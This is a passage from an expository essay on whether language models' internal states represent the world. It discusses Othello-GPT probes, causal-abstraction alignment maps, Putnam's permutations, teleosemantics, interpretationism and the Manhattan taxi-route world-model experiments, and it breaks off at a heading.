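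Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid the weaknesses of probes. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for linear maps from one model's internal states to another's. Similarity scores for the mapped states ranged from about 70% to 97%, even when the method had no matched examples to learn from. They regard this as stronger evidence for a model of the board than the earlier probes provided. But the scores measure how similar the networks are to each other, not how well they match a board. Two networks could arrange their internal states in the same way without those states being about Othello. Yuan and Søgaard also give some evidence about the board itself. In examples from their two best models, the square whose representation was most similar to that of the predicted move was right next to it.

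### Newman's objection and Putnam's permutations

The trouble with shared structure is much older than neural networks. In the 1920s Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this amounts to knowing almost nothing, because any collection of things has any structure you like, provided it has enough members.

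For a small example, take four internal states of any network, s1 to s4, and the four objects in Mary's world, which get bigger in the order cube, cylinder, torus, sphere. Pair them however you like, for instance:

- s3 with the cube
- s1 with the cylinder
- s4 with the torus
- s2 with the sphere

We can define a relation R that holds between one state and another when the first state's partner is smaller than the second's. R has exactly the structure of "is smaller than". Each of the 24 possible pairings yields such a relation. So if someone says that some relation among the four states mirrors the sizes of the objects, we learn only that there are at least four states, because any four things have a relation with that structure.

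An unrestricted probe can pair internal states with objects by using a lookup table with an entry for each state. To learn anything about the network, we have to choose the relation without looking at the answer, for example by requiring that bigger objects be paired with states that have larger activations. Most pairings fail this test. Restricting the probe to simple functions serves the same purpose.

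Simplicity doesn't solve the problem raised by Hilary Putnam's permutation argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Putnam argued that fixing the truth value of every sentence, even in every possible world, doesn't fix what the words refer to. We can shuffle the objects and change what each word refers to accordingly, as in the swap that turned M1 into M2, without changing any sentence's truth value.

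Othello allows a shuffle of this kind. Rotating the board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. The four possible opening moves trade places, C5 with F4 and D6 with E3. Suppose we take "C5" in Othello-GPT's transcripts to name the square we call F4, take the internal record we thought was about C5 to be about F4 too, and do the same for all 64 squares. Every game in the training data is still legal, every probe is as accurate as before, and every intervention works as well. The new translation is also as linear as the old one, because it uses the same weights with the squares renamed.

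We can rule out the rotated translation only by fixing the meanings of some of the words. If "C5" in the input and output means the square C5, then reading the internal record for C5 as a record of F4 gives the wrong legal moves in most positions. A guard with a partial manual is in the same situation. The known words limit what the others can mean, but their own meanings have to come from somewhere else. In Othello, they come from people who play the game and write down their moves.

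### Any algorithm, any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that interventions don't answer Newman's objection if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They might seem to answer it because a relation that somebody has merely defined shouldn't control a network's behavior.

Their theorem is about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. An alignment map translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. The map must be reversible so that researchers can change a variable and translate the result back into activations. In one task they studied, the network finishes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the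 giver is the first or the second person mentioned, and it outputs the other person's name.

To test the alignment, researchers run the network on this sentence and on another in which the first person is the giver. They translate both internal states, copy the variable's value from the second into the first, translate the result back and let the network finish. The network passes if it outputs "Kristi", as the algorithm would after the same change. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these tests that the network passes.

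The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all texts can.
- Different inputs lead to different internal states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough for the steps of the algorithm to fit into it in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task aligns perfectly with the network. The second and third assumptions suggest how. If every input produces a distinct internal state, a complicated enough map can identify the input from that state, run the algorithm on it and store the algorithm's variables. After an intervention, the map can choose an internal state that makes the rest of the network produce the required output. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep the inputs distinct and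 produce outputs. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

They also found such maps in practice, using language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Of the sizes they trained on, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned to finish the sentences. Yet with non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% for untrained, randomly initialized models of every size. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption.

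A smaller experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows that non-linear maps can obscure differences between a network's layers. They trained a three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are the same in both pairs or different in both. With linear maps, the alignment with an algorithm that compares each pair separately got much worse in the third layer, which might tell us where the comparisons happen. With non-linear maps, the alignment was nearly perfect at every layer, so that difference disappeared. Even a random network scored over 80% with the most complex map. However, an algorithm that simply copies the first item stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps.

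Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, reached a similar conclusion by counting. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build this function from simpler ones:

$$(a \lor b) \land \neg(a \land b) \qquad\text{or}\qquad (a \land \neg b) \lor (b \land \neg a)$$

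Only the left-hand algorithm has an inner step that means "both inputs are on", so the choice of algorithm affects what we take the neurons to be about.

Méloux and colleagues searched for parts of the network that could compute the function alone and found 85. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to map one or the other onto the network that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one. These counts leave out interpretations that only swap the labels 0 and 1, so Putnam's kind of shuffle would add to them.

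The networks were toy models, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

### How to restrict the translation

Allowing only linear maps blocks the theorem. Besides being convenient, linear maps suit how networks compute, since each layer begins by taking weighted sums and can readily use information in linear form. But networks need not keep everything in that form. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, though they knew of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Even a linear map may partly learn the task itself, since in the Pythia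 experiments linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

We could instead prefer the simplest translation that works. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would leave only one, and in their experiments it didn't. They also ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy, a problem that earlier work on probes also left unsolved.

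Simplicity is more useful for comparing the same network at different stages of training. The largest Pythia model began to finish the sentences correctly around training step 3,000. An alignment map with eight layers of its own was nearly perfect throughout, even before training, so its success isn't evidence that the network had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the network's own. Training evidently moved the information about who gives what to whom into a form that is easy to extract. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them toward the linear view, but that they can't justify it formally. The comparison still seems like good evidence, because the untrained network provides a baseline that a single score lacks.

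Another proposal is to count only structure that the system itself can use. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) describes a common view in philosophy that a structure's match with the world is trivial unless the system's later processes can use the structure. The eight-layer map fails this test because the network's later layers respond to the activations the map returns, but they don't contain the map and can't compute what it computes. An intervention that adds one vector to Othello-GPT's activations leaves much more of the computation to the network. But every translation does some of the computation, so it is hard to draw a sharp line.

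Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend causal abstraction. In their view, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations. If we permit every translation, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm. They don't mind this, because we can still use each translation to work out how to control the network. But most of these translations lack explanatory value. We rarely want to explain only the cases we have already seen, so a good translation should let us predict what the system will do in new ones.

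Their example is a child who sees two shapes and two faces and can tell whether the pairs match, meaning that both pairs are the same or both are different. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. If it doesn't, we were wrong about what the child's internal state represented, which was at best sameness among faces.

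The two main experiments in this area had different results on this test. When Sutter and colleagues tested an alignment map on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had learned facts about particular names. The Othello probes, by contrast, were trained on legal games, and interventions with them still worked on boards that no legal game could produce. That is a good reason to take Othello-GPT's board more seriously than the algorithm "found" in an untrained language model. But the test can't rule out the rotated board, which gives the same predictions for every position, legal or not.

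Generalization also bears on whether a network can be wrong. Suppose a network solves the matching task except that it treats one pair of different items as the same. If its internal state means "these two are the same", the network is wrong about that pair. But we could also translate the state as "these two are the same, or they are that odd pair", which fits the network perfectly and leaves no internal mistake, just as "the sensor reads locked" turned a false message about door 2 into a true one. Geiger and colleagues observe that misrepresentation seems to depend on sometimes preferring the translation that fits less well. They suggest we might prefer it because simpler algorithms may predict more, or because the larger system may treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it. If more training then removes the exception, the simpler translation will have correctly predicted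 the network's later behavior, and the translation that includes the exception will need rewriting.

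## What could give an internal state its content

The rotated Othello board passes every test that the ordinary board passes. If Othello-GPT's record for C5 is about C5 and not F4, the reason can't be that one translation works better than the other. Philosophers have long had the same problem with brains. A pattern of firing neurons can be about an edge or a predator, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* observes, it is at first sight rather mysterious how a mental state can be about anything. Some philosophers look for an explanation in the state's causes and history, and others in what it resembles or in the best overall account of the system. These theories differ on whether the message about door 2 is false.

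### Information and selection

Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. Neurons in the first visual area of the brain carry information about edges in much the same way. But every effect carries information about its cause, so if this were enough for content, almost everything would represent something. Mistakes would also be hard to explain. The same neurons can fire when someone looks at the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing in which people see edges that aren't there, and we want to count that as an error.

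Teleosemantics adds a condition about a state's history. It holds that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and evolution or learning preserved the state because it carried that information. The idea comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function and a heart that doesn't pump is defective. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Frogs snap at little black flying things, and the habit has persisted because those things were usually nutritious, so a frog that catches an inedible one has failed.

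In the warehouse, this makes the content of "locked" depend on how the developers trained the system. Suppose a network writes the messages, and every lock worked during training, so the sensor readings always matched the positions of the bolts. The developers could have scored the messages in several ways.

| How the developers scored the messages | What "locked" is about | The message about door 2 |
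|---|---|---|
| They pushed each door | The door | False |
| They checked the sensor log | The sensor reading | True |
| They asked a guard's opinion | Disputed: the door, or what guards believe | False if it is about the door; true if it is about guards' beliefs and they think door 2 is locked |

All three methods could produce identical networks, because the door, the sensor and the guard agreed on every training example. Yet the message about door 2 would be true after one kind of training and false after another. No probe could detect this difference, so we would have to look at the training records to find out whether the system is wrong about the door or means something else by "locked".

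Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained language model. It would produce the same text, but in their view its internal states would be about nothing, because no training selected them. They would also say its answers were neither correct nor incorrect. A little further training would begin to give the states content. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to explain content by what a system does now instead of how it was trained.

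### From text to the world

Unlike the warehouse network, which receives readings from real doors, a language model starts with text alone. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that text isn't enough for meaning. They imagine two castaways on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. The octopus may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the signal with coconuts. Any meaning in the reply seems to come from the castaway who reads it.

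Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet both conditions of teleosemantics. The world affected the people who wrote the training text, so patterns in the text carry information about the world. This connection is indirect, but most people also learn about enriched uranium indirectly, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

Selection is harder to establish. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and success depends only on the text. Developers then usually tune the model on people's preferences between answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare answers purely for factual accuracy. Training on their judgments makes the more accurate answers more likely, so it preserves internal states that help produce them. Those states persist because they carry information about the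 world, and carrying it becomes their function. This doesn't require the model to be very accurate. If it sometimes hallucinates, its states can still be about the world, and the hallucinations are then errors about the world, as on the representational reading.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that preference tuning is a relatively marginal procedure, since pretraining gives language models most of their abilities, so it would be odd if tuning determined whether their internal states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate matters. Simple animals have internal states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any. This reply is fair but leaves a narrower problem. Pretraining may already have produced the state that a model uses to answer questions about capital cities, and tuning may change only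 how the model words its answers. If so, it is unclear whether tuning selected that state. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit the claim to subjects on which the tuning emphasized accuracy.

They argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes be enough to give an internal state its content. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network that tracks the situation and works out the likely words from it can use fewer parameters than one that memorizes descriptions. Training on prediction therefore favors tracking the situation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which keeps an internal record of the board. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, because most text doesn't follow strict rules as Othello games do.

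By the same standard, adding a camera or a body to a system doesn't automatically give its internal states content about the world. The states of CLIP, a neural network, are unlikely to have such content, because its training rewards only matching pictures with captions. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast these systems with newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training preserves some internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

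### Facts, words or beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics to argue for a different conclusion, that the internal states of a pretrained language model represent which words occur together and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in annotators' judgments. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) similarly argues that a language model derives its connection to the world from human raters. Cojocariu adds that teleosemantics gained its credibility from its application to animals that evolved to feed and flee, and that it loses its explanatory force when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language.

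Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. A language model trained before the move would still name Warsaw. That answer is wrong if the model's task is to identify the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people usually write. Williams compares only these two tasks. The ICML paper suggests a third possibility, that the model's state is about what people believe, in which case "Warsaw" remains correct until the news spreads.

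To choose between these readings, we can ask what the model's scores depended on during training. In pretraining they depended on the next word in the text, whether or not the text was true. Williams concludes that the task of a purely pretrained model is to produce probable text. Preference tuning, in Williams's view, can give a model the task of answering truthfully, because raters reject false answers for being false. But raters also reject true answers that they believe are false, so the score depends on the rater's beliefs when they differ from the facts. Frogs have nothing like a rater, since an inedible object doesn't feed a frog whatever anyone believes about it. This difference supports the ICML paper's conclusion, at least for answers that people judged from memory.

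The conclusion is less convincing for other answers. Teachers sometimes mark schoolchildren's work wrongly, and we don't infer that the children's beliefs are about their teachers' opinions. But children can check some things for themselves, which a language model often can't do during training. Developers can also score some outputs without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by running a program the model has written. The internal states that helped to write the program then persist because the program worked. A single network may therefore contain some states about the world and others about what people believe.

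The most useful evidence would come from subjects on which the raters were wrong. If a model's internal state matches the facts on those subjects, even though training penalized this, then something other than the raters' beliefs probably shaped the state. If it matches the raters' beliefs instead, the result is harder to interpret, because the state could be an accurate record of those beliefs or a false record of the world that training happened to reward.

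According to the conference abstract *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, if networks represented only human representations, explaining a network by its internal representations would be fundamentally different from explaining an animal that way. The abstract says existing theories of content are unlikely to apply to networks unchanged and more plausibly apply with adjustments, though it is unclear which ones. The ICML paper treats the result as less of a problem, arguing that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world.

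### Resemblance that explains success

Other philosophers begin with resemblance in structure. Newman's objection shows that this resemblance is too common to give a state its content by itself. Williams reports broad agreement that the system must also exploit the resemblance, and that the resemblance must help explain why the system succeeds at some task.

The standard example is a rat's place cells, brain cells that are each most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighboring locations are strongly connected. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain can run through this network while the rat is still, and so find the shortest way to its goal. The rat gets there because the connections match the layout of its surroundings.

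For a system to exploit a resemblance, its processing must respond to the internal structure. The colors of neurons might form a pattern that matches something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to a neuron's color. The resemblance must also help explain the system's success. Distances between states of a frog's brain could happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

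In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein survey theories of representation, including informational and structural ones, and find strong evidence that language models represent the world. Williams is more cautious about the structural evidence. In one experiment, language models' internal states for color words were arranged in a way modestly similar to the colors themselves. Merullo and colleagues found that a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a vector to its internal state. The same vector turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that the processing responds to a relation between internal states.

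Finding a relation in a model's internal states that pairs countries with their capitals doesn't show that the relation is between the places rather than between the words for them. Word statistics can mirror colors just as they mirror geography, so a model might match the actual colors only as a side effect of matching how people use "turquoise" and "navy". Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on a record of the world or on word statistics. Texts probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so researchers could adjust a model's internal states to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely. If the model relies on a record of the real capitals, adjusting its states to fit them should improve its performance more. For a purely pretrained model, better performance means more probable text, and for one tuned on human preferences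 it can mean more truthful answers.

Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then moved the internal states for cities toward or away from the values for the cities' true locations. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while moving them closer helped only a little. Williams points out that neither model had preference tuning, so the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were rather than how accurate they were. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the rival hypothesis about word statistics.

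On a structural account, a false report can be like one misplaced street on a good map. The map still represents the city, because its resemblance to the city explains why people can find their way with it, and the misplaced street is an error. In the warehouse system, researchers could change the internal record of door 2 to the one for an open door. If the system then does its task better, the original record was wrong about the door.

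But someone still has to specify the task. If the task is to predict the sensor log, the change will make the system worse. Williams identifies the task from the training history, so the doubt about human raters applies here too. However, unlike the training history, the experiment can provide evidence about whether a model trained only to predict text uses a record of the world to do so.

### The best overall interpretation

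Interpretationists consider the system as a whole rather than looking for a special relation between each internal state and what it is about. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how this approach developed. In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out what people believe, want and mean from their behavior alone. In David Lewis's version, published the next year, the interpreter has all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including what is happening in his brain. Daniel Dennett later took up the behavioral approach with the "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

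Chalmers adapts Lewis's question to AI. The interpreter starts with a network's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment, and tries to work out what the system believes and wants. Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would do this continuously. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Instead of "desire" and "belief", Chalmers often prefers words like "goal" and "model", because they can apply even to a thermostat and don't presuppose a mind.

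A log of what a network represents would need more than a list of its active concepts. A system with active concepts for "kill" and "humans" might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The log would also have to distinguish beliefs from goals, because a system that believes banks often deny loans to a certain group is very different from one that aims to make that happen.

To identify a state's content, Chalmers draws on information, which concerns what causes the state, and use, which concerns what the state causes. Probes rely mostly on information and interventions mostly on use. Neither method can yet identify all of a system's contents. To train a probe, researchers must already know which statements are true, which is easy for Othello and hard for most other subjects. Interventions can have inconsistent effects. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome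 advises people to fly to Rome to see it, but doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". It is hard to say whether such a model believes that the tower is in Rome.

Chalmers suggests that a system has a false belief if it consistently gives the same wrong answer. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, it probably has no stable belief about the matter. If the warehouse system consistently answers that nobody can get through door 2 without a key, it probably has a false belief about the door. If it answers that the door is locked but that anyone can push it open, we should look for another translation of "locked".

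Content may depend on the environment, which complicates interpretation. Putnam imagined a distant planet where a different substance looks and behaves just like water. A person there who is otherwise just like someone on Earth would mean that substance by "water". Likewise, two identical warehouse networks could have different contents in different buildings. Chalmers proposes including the environment in the interpreter's evidence where possible, and otherwise using descriptions that avoid the problem, such as "the clear liquid around here".

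### Two interpretations of the same system

The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises an objection to this project that goes back to Willard Van Orman Quine and Davidson. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all the evidence about a system equally well. If so, there may be no single correct sequence of thoughts for a log to record.

Suppose the warehouse system can also send guards to lock doors. It sends one whenever a sensor reads "open" and never sends one to door 2. Two interpretations fit this behavior:

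- The system wants the doors bolted, and believes that a door is bolted whenever its sensor reads "locked". It has a false belief about door 2.
- The system wants the sensors to read "locked", and has only true beliefs about what they read. It has no beliefs about bolts.

We might try to decide between the two interpretations by giving the system a magnet that makes a sensor read "locked" while the door is open. If the system uses the magnet, this seems to favor the second interpretation. But we can keep the first by adding that the system believes the magnet bolts the door. If it doesn't use the magnet, we can keep the second by adding that it believes the magnet won't work. Actions depend on beliefs and desires together, so we can save a mistaken account of one by changing our account of the other.

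One reply is to impose stricter standards of rationality. A system that knows a lot about locks would be foolish to think that a magnet on the sensor moves the bolt, so an interpretation that avoids this belief is better. According to the abstract, strict constraints might work but need a justification. Chalmers expects AI systems to satisfy at least the principle that a system acts in ways it believes will bring about what it wants, but both interpretations of the warehouse system satisfy that principle.

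Lewis and Chalmers can also use evidence from inside the network. If the network keeps separate records of the bolt and the sensor, and only the sensor record affects where it sends guards, that is good evidence that its goal is for the sensors to read "locked". This evidence depends on how we translate the internal states, so Putnam's permutations and the problem of unrestricted alignment maps arise again. The evidence still narrows the possible translations, because they must now fit the mechanism as well as the behavior.

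The abstract's other option is to give up interpretationism. If selection determines content, the training records could support one interpretation even when the system's present behavior doesn't. Or we could accept that some ties can't be broken. People often compare this to measuring in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where different numbers describe the same temperature. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the two interpretations differ on whether the message for door 2 is false. But a guard who knows that both interpretations fit the evidence knows not to rely on the message.

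Both interpretations may also be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of networks' internal states may not match human concepts, because networks learn under very different pressures from humans. The state behind "locked" might stand for a mixture of the sensor reading, the time of day and how often people have used the door. It could represent that mixture accurately or inaccurately, and neither "the bolt is across" nor "the sensor reads locked" would translate it well.

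### Behavior first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think researchers often start in the wrong place, by finding a promising internal state and checking it against a list of the features of belief. On one such list, beliefs are mostly true, are coherent, work the same way across topics and guide what the system does. Probes for truth have had mixed success by this standard. One early probe separated true statements from false but failed when statements contained negations. Later work found a pair of directions for truth, one of which depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative.

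Even a successful probe might not have found truth, because, as Friedman and Duede point out, "widely believed by experts" may apply to nearly the same sentences as "true". They also distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A guard might accept on an ordinary night that a door is locked, but check it when there are diamonds in the warehouse. Acceptance varies with the stakes and belief responds to evidence, so to tell which one a system has, we need to change both the stakes and the evidence and watch what it does.

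Friedman and Duede take an example from research on electric fish, which adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers had studied this response using signals that covered the whole fish. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede recommend that researchers studying language models also start with behavior, in many kinds of conversation, and use it to guide the search for mechanisms.

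Geng and colleagues asked language models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. They also had the models make a related choice, in this case between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the question or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted significantly. This is useful to know before deploying a model, even if we haven't decided whether models have beliefs.

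Friedman and Duede also call for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Adding a second sensor could be such a test for the message about door 2, if the guard watches what the system does as well as what it displays. Such tests are a good way to find relevant evidence, but they can't remove the indeterminacy, because we could again adjust the system's supposed beliefs and desires to fit the results.

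### What a language model is a model of

Philosophers of science ask a related question about maps, equations and other models that people use to learn about something else. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant applies this question to language models and compares three kinds of answer. A model might represent whatever it resembles, whatever its users intend it to represent, or whatever the norms for its use determine that it represents.

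The first answer makes it hard to explain inaccurate models, since a bad map of a city may not resemble the city closely. The second makes it hard to explain misuse. Someone who takes wrong turns in Brussels while following a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which may still be accurate. Ruyant prefers norms because they allow for both inaccuracy and misuse. A guard who relies on the message about door 2 might likewise have an inaccurate display or be misusing an accurate one.

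Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate. A conversation with a chatbot is then a fiction in which the model helps users imagine how an appropriate conversation would go. Ruyant gives several reasons why the model doesn't represent the world directly. Some tokens, such as the "und", "es" and "ired" of "undesired", are fragments of words and stand for nothing in the world. The training data are texts, and the makers call the product a language model. On this view, confabulations aren't defects, because the makers didn't design the model to be accurate about the world.

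These reasons aren't very strong. The letters in a newspaper don't stand for anything in the world either, but the sentences they form do. Developers also tune many models for factual accuracy, and Ruyant includes factual constraints among those that determine which texts are appropriate. So even if a language model represents only appropriate texts, it misrepresents them when it confabulates an answer that its developers would reject.

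On a norm-based view, the evidence for what an output means is in manuals, makers' instructions and established practice. If "locked" describes the bolt according to the warehouse manual, the message about door 2 is an error, even if the developers trained the network on the sensor log. The manual determines what the guard may take the display to mean. This is compatible with a teleosemantic account on which training makes the network's internal state about the sensor.

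In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval doubts that scientists who use standard networks are using representations. Each parameter in a simple statistical model has an interpretable role, such as measuring how much a harvest depends on rainfall, but nobody assigns such roles to the millions of parameters in a deep network. Scientists draw conclusions from the network's output without reasoning about which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the world. Probes don't solve this problem, in Kieval's view, because showing that a network uses some information doesn't give people a representation they can reason with. Some philosophers define representation by the practices that justify conclusions drawn from a model, but Kieval thinks this definition risks becoming trivial if it covers every network that predicts well.

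Kieval proposes building what scientists know about the subject into the network's design, which gives its structure a meaning in light of that knowledge. Engineers who know that a lock and its sensor can fail separately could give the warehouse network one variable for the bolt and another for the sensor's reading. If the message about door 2 is false, they can then check whether the network has the wrong value for the bolt or uses the word "locked" for the sensor's reading. They would still have to confirm that the trained network uses the two variables as they intended.

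## What prediction training fixes in a world model

Developers rarely have someone to check whether every door in a warehouse is bolted, so they often train a network to predict recorded data, such as the next sensor reading or the next word. This training can teach the network about hidden things, such as the position of a bolt, but only as far as the recorded data depend on them. If two possible worlds would produce the same observations, they require the same predictions, so the training favors neither.

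### Two locks, one record

Suppose two doors start out bolted, and each has a sensor that registers the position of the key mechanism but not the bolt. Lock A works normally. In lock B, the bolt slides back the first time someone turns the key and then jams there.

| Turns of the key | Bolt in lock A | Bolt in lock B | Sensor on either door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | across | across | locked |
| 1 | back | back | open |
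| 2 | across | back | locked |
| 3 | back | back | open |
| 4 | across | back | locked |

Lock A has two states, and lock B has three because its bolt can be drawn back while the sensor reads "locked". The two locks still produce the same record, however often people turn the key. If we train one copy of a network on each lock's record and keep everything else about the training the same, the two trained networks will be identical.

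Suppose each copy has an internal state that is active after an even number of turns. If we translate this state as "the bolt is across", it is right about lock A but wrong about lock B from the second turn on. It is right about both locks if we translate it as "the sensor reads locked". The network's predictions are perfect under either translation, so we can't use them to choose between the two.

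In general, two histories $h$ and $h'$ call for the same predictions if they give every possible future the same probability:

$$\Pr(\text{future} \mid h) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid h')$$

For lock B, "no turns" and "two turns" are such a pair, so a perfect predictor can treat them as one state. That changes if someone occasionally pushes the door and the record includes the result. The door stays shut after no turns and opens after two, so a good predictor of that record has to keep track of the bolt, or of something that stands in for it.

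Ptolemy's model of the heavens had the same problem. As Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, it predicted observations from Earth accurately but implied that the Moon came twice as close at some times as at others. Records of the Moon's direction couldn't reveal this error because they don't show its distance, but the Moon's apparent size could, since it doesn't double as the model implies.

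### Accurate directions, incoherent maps

Even when the data distinguish two states, a network can score well on next-token prediction without distinguishing them, because the states may allow the same next tokens and differ only in what they allow several tokens later. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied this problem for worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. They proved that a network that always gets the set of legal next tokens exactly right has recovered all the legal sequences, but getting the set almost right guarantees very little.

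Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that has no information about the board and always gives all seven columns the same probability is right about the legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the street map as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, and turned each ride into a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and random walks. The transformers did very well by ordinary standards, with between 96% and 99% of their routes valid. The one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

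Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated places consistently. In the compression test, two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two routes led to different situations, and the network should identify the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. The table gives scores out of 1. The last column shows how often the network still produced a valid route when each of its turns had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

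| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They also drew the map implied by the routes that the network trained on random walks produced. Some streets labeled northwest ran east, and others would have to pass above other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they took correct routes and added errors at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan's.

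The map doesn't establish that the network has a false picture of Manhattan, because drawing it required assuming that the routes came from a single set of streets. The compression test suggests they did not. The network's predictions depend on how the taxi reached an intersection as well as on which intersection it is. Its internal state may be closer to "a route like this one usually continues north", which could be accurate without describing any street. The directions can still be wrong, because "north" has its ordinary meaning in them. A passenger sent north where there is no street has received a wrong direction, however the network's internal states are interpreted.

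The random walks also show how much the training data matter. Shortest paths rarely show what follows an unusual turn, so a network can predict them well while learning little about most of the legal alternatives. Random walks cover those alternatives, and the network trained on them could handle detours. The same was true in Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games passed both tests and one trained on championship games did poorly.

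### Kepler or Newton

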